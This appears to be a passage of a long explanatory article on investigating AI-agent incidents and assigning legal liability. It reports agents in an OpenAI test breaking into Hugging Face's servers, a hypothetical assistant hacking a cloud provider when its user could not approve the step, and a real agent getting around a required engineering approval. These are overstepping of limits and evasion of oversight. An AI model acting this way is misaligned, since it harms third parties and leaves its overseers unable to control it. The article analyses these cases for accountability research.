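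The two reports give slightly different accounts of motive. According to OpenAI's report, agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, which is compatible with an interest in the scorer but not specific to it. Where the reports agree, they are not two independent confirmations, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it.

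OpenAI had also contained the problem before the outside investigators began work on 29 July. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for the research systems involved. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. As at Replit, the most urgent repairs restricted what an agent could reach, and engineers could make them without establishing why the agent had acted as it did.

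Motive matters more for preventing similar incidents under different conditions. OpenAI plans to change how it trains its models and to monitor their chains of thought more. Training may help explain the agents' motive. According to OpenAI's report, the company had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The agents that set up the July message board had gone through training while the earlier, unintended board was available.

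The agents may have learned the habit in training. Their reasoning in July can't show whether they did, because a model has no reliable access to what its training rewarded. Researchers would have to examine the training data or train models under different conditions, and the outside investigation did neither.

### Who decides what investigators may see?

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and both sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. Outside readers therefore have to trust the investigators'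 paraphrases for much of the evidence about motive.

Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the computing credit. They also disclose that they knew a report like this might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent", noting that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them run its models on the data at an unusually high rate.

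Critics have objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the scope, can edit the result and decides whether to invite the investigators again. Some want an AI equivalent of the bodies that investigate air crashes, which can demand evidence from an airline and publish their findings without its permission.

The investigators' record answers part of this criticism. They found that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was inadequate, obtained a better one and published findings embarrassing to the company. But they depended on OpenAI agreeing to provide the transcripts. If it had refused, they could only have reported the gap or withdrawn.

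METR had asked for more access than the August investigation received a few weeks later, as the table shows. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

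| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the message board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
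| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report did this well for the agents' conduct and fairly well for their motives.

However, access to models and training data would not be enough to establish the company's responsibility. The August investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of its advice on 27 June to let the test continue and its decision to resume testing on 7 July.

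## Can a machine's explanation settle who pays for harm?

When an AI system causes harm, a court deciding who must pay has to consider both why the system acted as it did and who should have prevented the harm. These questions are easy to confuse. The agents' reasoning helped explain the attack on Hugging Face, but a claim for damages would depend mainly on whether OpenAI should have isolated its test systems better.

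### What a claimant has to prove

Most such claims would rest on negligence or product liability. A defendant is negligent if they owed someone a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. The elements of negligence are much the same across common-law countries, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The agency wrote it after meeting more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

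Product liability depends on the product's condition rather than the maker's conduct, so a careful company may still have to pay for harm caused by a defective product.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Do the system's reasons matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty: the defendant had to take care not to harm the claimant | No |
| Negligence | Breach: the defendant took too little care | Mainly if they had warned the defendant of the danger |
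| Negligence | Causation: the lack of care led to the harm | Sometimes |
| Negligence | Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates | No |
| Product liability | Defect: the product was less safe than people may expect | Rarely, since unsafe behaviour may be enough |
| Product liability | Causation: the defect led to the harm | Sometimes |
| Product liability | Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates | No |

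Whether an agent's reasons matter to causation depends on which precaution the defendant failed to take. If an agent deletes a database that the company should never have let it reach, as at Replit, its reasons don't matter. But if the claimant argues that the company should have instructed the agent to leave the database alone, the court needs to know something about how the agent makes decisions, because if the agent would have ignored the instruction, failing to give it did not cause the harm.

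An AI agent's stated reasons can help prove that a company breached its duty of care if the company saw them before the harm. If staff read that an agent was looking for a way into another company's servers, they had a warning, and a careful company would have investigated. Even an account that misrepresents why the agent acted is a reason to check if it mentions breaking into servers.

### The agent that didn't ask

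IMDA's paper applies these elements to an invented case. Company Y offers the public an agent that can operate a computer much as a person does. A customer, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document, stored by the cloud company Z, that contains her name, phone number and credit card details. She tells the agent to ask permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase.

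Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get the data. The hack prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's chain of thought, it considered the hack a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

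For Alice, the agent's reasoning mostly repeats what is already in the records. Her prompt is on file and proves that she told the agent to ask. The reasoning adds that the agent had taken this instruction into account. IMDA suggests that this could make any weakness in her prompt irrelevant, since the agent would probably have ignored a better one too. But the agent's stated reason was that it couldn't reach her, so an extra sentence such as "if I don't answer, stop" might have worked. An engineer could test this by running the task many times with and without that sentence.

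Even if it worked, Alice might not be at fault for leaving it out. Members of the group proposed judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Few such users would expect a class booking to end in a break-in, and IMDA's paper acknowledges that constant monitoring would be a large burden.

The case has no separate deployer, because Y both built the agent and provides it to customers. The reasoning is more damaging to Y than to Alice because it suggests that the agent could identify a high-impact action and then decide for itself whether to ask. Y could have built software that held any such action until Alice approved it. That would have stopped the hack even if the agent's stated reason for not asking was false, provided the agent had classified the action as high-impact beforehand.

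The reasoning can't show whether Y tested how well the agent followed instructions, what any tests found, or whether other companies in the industry use such a hold. A claimant would need Y's documents and evidence of industry practice to prove that Y fell below a reasonable standard.

The reasoning suggests a weakness in how the developer's underlying model follows instructions, since it gave a full class more weight than a rule about permission. But even a carefully trained model may do this occasionally. How often it does so, and whether the developer knew and warned Y, would be better evidence of the developer's fault than one transcript. The developer might also have trained the model to refuse illegal acts, and a court could examine that safeguard without deciding why the agent sought the data.

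All of this assumes that the chain of thought is accurate, which IMDA doubts in its paper for the reasons Barez and colleagues gave. The claimants also face two obstacles unrelated to the agent's reasons.

The first is duty, because Y had no direct relationship with Z or with the people whose data leaked, and a court may hesitate to make it owe a duty to the whole world. The second is remoteness, the rule that a defendant pays only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable. Some of the group thought hacking was an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant, but generally only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it happens. If a company's trading agent steals from other accounts, the company may not have foreseen the theft, but it should have foreseen that the agent could lose people money.

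The break-in may also be more foreseeable than it looks. A member of the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent got around this requirement and released the fix. Companies that know of such incidents will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the break-in in Alice's case.

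The agent may have hacked Z even though everyone took reasonable care, and then nobody would pay under negligence. The group discussed strict liability as an alternative. Under one version, a single company would compensate the victims first and then recover money from others in the chain. Supporters wanted to spare victims a long technical dispute, while critics objected that companies that had invested in safeguards would owe as much as those that hadn't.

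### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal decided one well-known case without learning why the system made its mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after travelling. Another page on the airline's site gave the correct rule, which did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim.

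Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answer, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

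The chatbot might have invented the rule, misread the correct page or repeated an old policy. An engineer would want to know which, but the tribunal didn't need to, because Moffatt had relied on the answer and lost money whichever it was.

The case was unusually simple because the harmful answer was visible, the correct rule was on the same website, and Moffatt dealt only with Air Canada. He would have had more to prove if the chatbot had raised his fare without giving a visible answer, or if Air Canada had blamed the chatbot's supplier.

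### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is meant to help in harder cases. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected by one day last May. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law.

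Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to tidy the files on her home computer, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The company has the logs, the test results and the engineers. If her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

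The court must presume that the agent was defective if she shows any of the following:

- The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Under the Directive's introductory notes (Council of the EU, 2024), a product that lacks records the law requires it to keep breaches a safety rule, so a company can't gain by leaving out a required log. Once the woman has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

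A further presumption applies when a case is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The notes give the example of a causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She can show that this is too difficult without having to explain the system.

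These rules leave her with much less need for an explanation, but the company may still offer one to rebut any of the presumptions. It might produce reasoning in which the agent concluded that she had asked it to remove the photographs, and the court could compare that with her actual instruction. The company now has to persuade the court, instead of leaving her to find out what went wrong.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Discovering a fault is easier than explaining it, so developers who can't explain their models won't necessarily qualify for this defence. If repeated testing would have shown that the agent sometimes deletes photographs, the defect was discoverable even if nobody knew why the agent did so.

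The Directive would do much less for the victims in Alice's case. It compensates only natural persons, so Z, a company, could not claim. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but the agent leaked people's data without destroying or corrupting it. Those people would probably have no claim for money lost to identity thieves unless the leak also caused a recognised type of damage, such as medically recognised psychological harm. Someone whose loan application a bank's model wrongly rejects would face the same difficulty.

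The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped with such losses. It would have set common EU rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The EU withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*. Victims not covered by the Product Liability Directive must rely on national law, and some of the 27 member states may require them to prove exactly how the system went wrong.

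### When the explanation moves the blame

An explanation can affect who pays for harm even if nobody uses it as evidence of what happened inside the system. If a system gives a doctor reasons for its diagnosis, a court may decide that she should have noticed their flaws.

In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) explore this question with two imaginary diagnostic systems. The "Oracle" gives a diagnosis without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" explains its diagnosis as well as a human doctor could.

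A doctor who follows the Oracle when it is wrong can argue that she had no means of detecting the error, so the manufacturer may bear some or all of the liability. If she overrides it when it is right, she bears all of it herself. Let L be the cost of full liability, s the share she bears for following a wrong diagnosis, and p the chance that the system is right. Her expected costs are

cost of following = (1 − p) · s · L

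cost of overriding = p · L

Following the system costs the doctor less whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s). If she bears half the liability for a wrong diagnosis (s = 1/2), that threshold is one third. A doctor who cared only about being sued would then follow a system that is right 40% of the time, although her patients would be better off if she ignored it. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from lawsuits over what helps the patient.

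With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears full liability for following a wrong diagnosis, because the explanation gave her the chance to catch it. She can accept every diagnosis or assess each one herself. The model gives her a diligence k and the explanation a quality E, both between 0 and 1, and assumes that

chance of catching a wrong diagnosis = k · p · E

chance of rejecting a right diagnosis = (1 − k) · (1 − p · E)

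Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and a doctor has a diligence of 0.8. If she accepts all its outputs, her expected cost is 0.30L. If she checks them with the help of a perfect explanation, it falls to about 0.17L. With an explanation of quality 0.5, checking costs about 0.31L, slightly more than accepting everything. A good explanation therefore gives her a reason to check the outputs herself.

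The figures are hypothetical, and the result assumes that better explanations help doctors catch mistakes. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps recovered at best a modest part of the accuracy that clinicians lost to biased models. If a court treated a heatmap as an AI Colleague's explanation, it would hold doctors liable for errors that the heatmap had not helped them find.

Wei and colleagues think responsibility should return to the manufacturer if the reasons a system gives don't match how it reached its diagnosis and a diligent doctor couldn't have noticed. This is fair in principle, but somebody must first show that the reasons were false, and a doctor usually can't run the necessary tests.

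Wei and colleagues argue that once a system is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer should care more about explainability than about further accuracy, because explanations transfer control and responsibility to the doctor. They think this would keep doctors in charge of their decisions. But shifting responsibility this way would also reward manufacturers for supplying reasons that sound complete, whether or not doctors can use them.

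Injured patients may add to the pressure on doctors by suing them even when the system is at fault, because a doctor's carelessness can be easier to prove than a software defect. Wei and colleagues cite an official evaluation that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, under the rules that the new Directive replaces.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system similarly takes the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers. Gujral (2026), in *Book Excerpt*, adds that companies or states may deliberately design systems this way.

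An instruction to keep a human involved doesn't prevent this by itself. The trade body techUK (2026) warns that oversight becomes meaningless when people lack the time, training, authority or information for it, and that these people then become liable by default. When people oversee agents, lack of time may be the main problem. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

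A lawsuit over American health insurance shows how much can depend on the human's role. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the suit, which alleges that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to deny care that physicians had approved. The claimants say the company knew that 90% of the tool's denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

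If the case depended on that point, any explanation from the tool would be weaker evidence than how often the reviewers departed from its predictions and what happened to those who did. A bank could similarly blame a loan officer for overlooking a bad reason, even if the bank's targets had left her no time to check.

### Whose intention counts?

A person can be negligent without meaning harm, but laws against hacking usually require some guilty state of mind. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it if they have lost at least $5,000.

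One of OpenAI's agents wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had written this before breaking in, it would be strong evidence of intent. But a court cannot convict an AI agent, and would not automatically treat its knowledge as the company's. OpenAI's staff would be implicated only if they had read the sentence in time to intervene, or had known from other evidence what the agents were doing.

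Dickinson Wright points out that an influential statement of American agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. This makes it hard for a company to avoid responsibility by calling its AI agent independent, but it doesn't establish that the company intended everything the agent did, any more than a builder intends to cut a cable when his drill goes too deep. At a Washington panel reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

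Courts have looked for the human state of mind behind a program before. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case that IMDA's paper discusses, a technical fault led two programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted the trades reversed, arguing that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority of the court considered what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the software, found that he hadn't known of the mistake, and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the result would have recognised a gross error.

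Those programs followed fixed rules, so their programmer had at least chosen how they would respond, but the developer of a language model may never have considered the act in question. If courts looked only at the developer's thoughts, a company could avoid liability by building agents whose conduct nobody could predict. The dissenting judge's approach avoids that problem, also without relying on the machine's reasons.

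Mukherjee and Chang (2026) instead propose using an AI system's operating characteristics as a proxy for human fault. If a system regularly breaks into servers when a task is hard, for instance, that might be evidence that its developer was careless. The proxy would depend on the system's pattern of behaviour, so a single explanation would be weak evidence.

Congress is considering whether to lower the intent requirement. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. It would also apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent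 that "recklessly causes" damage. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

For developers, the best evidence would be what the company had learned from tests and earlier incidents. Under the rule for operators, the agent's reasoning could matter more, depending on whose recklessness counts. If it is the agent's, a court would have to ask whether the agent had disregarded a known risk, and its chain of thought might be the main evidence. If it is the operator's, the court would look at how the company had used the agent. Hawley seems to have meant the operator's recklessness. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as proposing to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

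The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. The bill is separate from the similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Hawley is also a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would avoid questions of intent by treating AI systems as products. Under that act, a deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*.

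### Tracing the choices people made

An article on AIhub argues that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and decided where to use it. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed examining those decisions in order, using a framework that divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers (The Brighter Side of News, *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*). The questions in this table apply those layers to Alice's agent.

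| Layer | What an investigator might ask |
|---|---|
| Objective | Did the developer reward the model for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so? |
| Training and alignment | How did it train the model to treat a user's restrictions? |
| Deployment | Why did Y let the agent act without a technical approval step? |
| User's instructions | What did Alice ask for and forbid? |
| Care after release | Had Y or the developer ignored reports of agents avoiding approvals? |

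At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. Being part of the chain would not be enough to make someone liable, but a company could not excuse a known kind of failure by saying it was unable to predict the particular output.

The agent's chain of thought might suggest where to look first. An investigator who reads its concern about the class filling up, for example, could ask how the developer had rewarded speed. But the answers would come from people, documents and tests. Hilbert's framework also doesn't calculate anybody's share, so a court would still have to decide how much Y's missing approval step mattered compared with the developer's training.

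Claimants would struggle to get the evidence they need from the companies. Hilbert therefore suggests a presumption that would require a company to show it had taken adequate care once foreseeable harm had occurred. The European rules instead presume a defect or a causal link, but Hilbert's presumption would have a similar effect. The company would have to explain its own conduct, which it can do much better than it can explain its model's.

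### One harm and several companies

An error can also pass through several companies' systems before it harms anyone. A bank might buy data from one firm and a model from another, then have a third adapt the model for lending. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* why failures are hard to trace through such a chain. Companies often don't document what they depend on, and one system's output may become another's input or training data. Different causes can also produce the same output. A low credit score might result from an outdated bank balance, a badly adapted model or a customer who really has no savings, and the bank may see only the score.

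The bank may also be unable to repeat what happened. Percy and Garcez observe that developers revise the most advanced models without announcing a schedule in advance, and that even the owners only weakly understand the new capabilities and limits. Agents can make the chain even longer. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others. No one can then easily reconstruct who decided what. Each agent might give a sensible reason for its own step, though none has information about the whole task.

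Weinstock and his colleagues propose classifying AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them, somewhat as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves. A company that runs a chatbot would be responsible for it much as an owner is for a dog. The comparison works less well for a free model that thousands of people have copied and changed, because it may have no obvious owner.

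When several companies are liable for the same damage, the Product Liability Directive lets the victim claim the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards €8,000 for the deleted photographs and finds both the agent's maker and a component supplier liable. The woman can collect all €8,000 from the maker, which can then pursue the supplier for a share. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the maker bears that loss instead of her. Hilbert draws a comparison with Superfund, the American law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter can face the full cost of a clean-up when the harm is indivisible.

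The woman already has her money. The two companies may still argue about why the agent deleted the photographs, since the reason could determine how much each pays, but they can examine the components and hire experts.

Companies can also agree by contract, in advance, how much each will pay for harm. Dickinson Wright describes one major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the terms are enforceable, the customer pays even when the provider's training caused the mistake, and would still pay if the error were perfectly explained. A small business has little power to negotiate such a clause.

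Contracts normally bind only the people who agree to them. Alice accepted Y's terms, which make her responsible for everything the agent does, but that can't take away Z's right to sue Y. IMDA's paper notes, however, that such disclaimers may affect whether Y owed a duty or how far it extended. The Directive is stricter and forbids companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. It lets the maker of a finished product agree with a small software firm not to seek repayment from it, but the maker must still compensate the victim in full.

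## What can support accountability where explanations fail?

A court can order compensation without learning why an AI system caused harm. But compensation rules don't help an applicant who wants a bank to reconsider her loan application, or a regulator who suspects that the bank refuses loans to people because of where they live. Both need evidence about how the system decides, and a way to check that evidence.

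### Models simple enough to read

If people can read a model, nobody has to trust a separate explanation of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a patient or defendant can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

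Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that race affected its output, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can imitate the scores well by using race even if COMPAS does not.

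On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules that a computer had learned from the data were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, they predict no arrest. The algorithm that found them, CORELS, looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

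share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces mistakes by at least one percentage point.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%). A defendant could check the three rules against his own record in a minute. Short rules aren't necessarily fair, but he could see that the rule for 18-to-20-year-olds treats men and women differently and challenge that in court.

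Rudin argues that readable models are often not significantly less accurate when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or income, though many engineers assume otherwise. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared on the same data differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by reading the models, which helped them find and correct problems in the data.

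Rudin also reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with data of this kind, but lending data are similar, so a bank should at least try a readable model. Building one takes skilled analysts and can take a lot of computing. A readable model also gives a company less to sell, because anyone can copy three rules. She therefore considers a law against using a black box where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are for the same task, which would show how much accuracy, if any, the bank gains by using an opaque one.

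Readable models don't solve every problem with explanations. People who could read a model of New York flat prices were worse at correcting its biggest mistake than people who couldn't. A lender with a simple formula can still choose which reason to give for a refusal, but an applicant who has the whole formula can work out the other reasons herself.

The harder objection is that, for many tasks, no model that people can read is able to do the work. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but replies that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". For example, three rules about age and past offences can't process a doctor's letter as a large language model (LLM) can.

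Leonelli proposes using a language model to read the text of a case and a Bayesian network, which people can inspect, to make the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of relevant facts connected by probabilities. For a welfare benefit, experts would draw up the network in advance, the language model would extract facts such as income and residence from the application, and the network would calculate the result. A refused claimant could then dispute a particular fact or connection. Leonelli reports no experiment testing the proposal, and he regards translating ordinary language into the network's facts as its most uncertain part.

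### Reasons that determine the decision

Researchers have tested a similar division of labour with strict rules instead of probabilities. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's written criteria into separate conditions and the logic that joins them.
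2. It searches the patient's record for evidence on each condition. If the record is silent, a stated policy may supply a value. Otherwise the condition stays unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. The solver lists the assumptions behind the decision and finds the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse it.
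5. A language model puts the result into ordinary words.

Suppose a trial requires

age ≥ 18 and cancer stage = IV and kidney function ≥ 60

and a patient is 62, has stage III cancer and has no kidney test on record. Her stage contradicts the second condition, so the solver finds her ineligible. It reports that progression to stage IV would make her eligible, on the assumption that her kidney function is high enough.

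A chatbot could write the same sentence even if it had rejected her for another reason. VERDICT calculates the decision from the listed conditions, so a condition it identifies as decisive was decisive, at least within the solver.

This didn't make the decisions less accurate. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT using GPT-4.1 matched the reference answers 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best of the researchers' direct prompts to the same model. A panel of five GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers, and a clinician checked a sample of them.

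To test whether the reasons were faithful, the researchers took patients whom a system had rejected and edited their records so that the stated reasons no longer applied. Then they ran the system again and calculated

flip rate = decisions that changed to "eligible" ÷ edited records that passed a check

Systems that relied on a language model to decide had flip rates between 26.6% and 65.0%. Such a system may have given a false reason for excluding a patient, or a true one while omitting another that was sufficient on its own. Either way, a patient who fixed the stated problem would still be turned away.

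VERDICT's flip rate is 100% if someone changes the facts inside the solver. When the researchers edited the written record and had VERDICT read it again, the rate was 84.3%, a figure that appears only in an appendix. Even that figure is uncertain, because a clinician who examined 15 of the edited records used for VERDICT judged only seven valid. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated a rate of 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%.

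To test consistency, the researchers wrote a policy for what to assume when a record is missing information, then checked whether each system's decisions followed it. Language models with the policy in their prompt made the required decision in 65 to 68% of cases. This rose to only 71 to 81% when the researchers also worked out each condition for them and applied the policy to it. The solver always follows the policy once it has the right inputs. For a refused applicant, this consistency may matter as much as a faithful explanation, because someone else with the same recorded facts would get the same answer.

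A clinician also compared written rationales, without knowing which system had produced them, on whether they were grounded in the record and useful for deciding what to do next. The clinician rated VERDICT's rationales better than an earlier system's in 13 of 16 cases and tied in the other three. Compared with the direct prompt's rationales, VERDICT's were rated better in 11 cases, tied in two and worse in three. These samples are small, and the clinicians who took part in the study were co-authors who knew its aims.

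On another set of 363 pairs, this time using GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official answer 59 times. The researchers traced every case.

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT and the official answer treated missing information differently | 31 |
| The official answer reflected relevance to the patient more than strict eligibility | 14 |
| VERDICT misread the trial's criteria | 10 |
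| The patient's record could not settle a criterion | 3 |
| Part of the trial's text was missing | 1 |

The ten misreadings are only 2.8% of all the decisions, but they are dangerous because the solver reasons correctly from whatever it receives, even if that input is wrong. In at least four of 40 trials that the researchers checked, the language model dropped one end of a range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". VERDICT could then produce a valid proof that a 70-year-old qualifies for a trial that excludes him. The same thing happens if the model misses a diagnosis in the patient's record. The researchers warn that a formal proof may lead reviewers to check the extracted facts less carefully. Their patient records were short and synthetic, while real hospital records are longer and often contradictory.

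Clinical trials suit this method because they have written criteria. A bank could use it for a rule such as "savings must cover six months of repayments", but not for a prediction of default that a model has learned from past loans. An improper factor could also affect the decision before the solver starts. If the rule requires a "stable income", the language model might judge the same work history less stable when the applicant's postcode is in a poor area. The solver would then correctly report that unstable income caused the refusal, but its report would not mention the postcode.

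### Proof that the bank followed its rule

A reader can check VERDICT's decision because the rules are visible. But a bank may want to hide its lending rule from competitors, and a tax authority has to hide how it selects returns for audit so that cheats can't adapt. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue that publishing a rule is often unnecessary and never quite enough, because someone who is refused can still wonder whether the decision followed the published rule.

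They argue that she needs procedural regularity, which means that the organisation fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody. Cryptography can prove this while keeping the rule secret. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from its rule and a secret key. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but the bank can't later swap in another rule that matches it. With each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to this applicant's data, gives this result, without revealing anything more.

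Such a proof would have caught the lender who gave a refused applicant false weights that still added up to her correct score. The lender could not have proved the false weights to her unless it had committed to them, and then it would have had to refuse another applicant whom its real formula approved. Each applicant would only need to check their own proof against the same published string, so nobody would see anyone else's data.

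Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. A bank could prove that it had applied a foolish or unjust rule to every customer. They also describe ways to prove some other facts, such as that a credit rule ignores race. In *accountable algorithms* (2016), a summary of the work for the law blog Balkinization, they suggest that policymakers ask for invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for any input. But a rule that ignores race may still use postcodes as a proxy for race.

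The bank also has to design its system for such proofs from the start, and they can be inefficient. For a language model, a proof could at most establish that a particular version produced a particular answer from a particular text, but not why it did so or whether the balance in that text was six months out of date.

### Records of what happened

To find the outdated balance, an investigator needs a record of what the system received. An opinion article in the Observer recommends recording what happens around the model instead of asking the model for its reasons. The record would cover what the customer asked, what data the system retrieved, what it sent and what actions it took.

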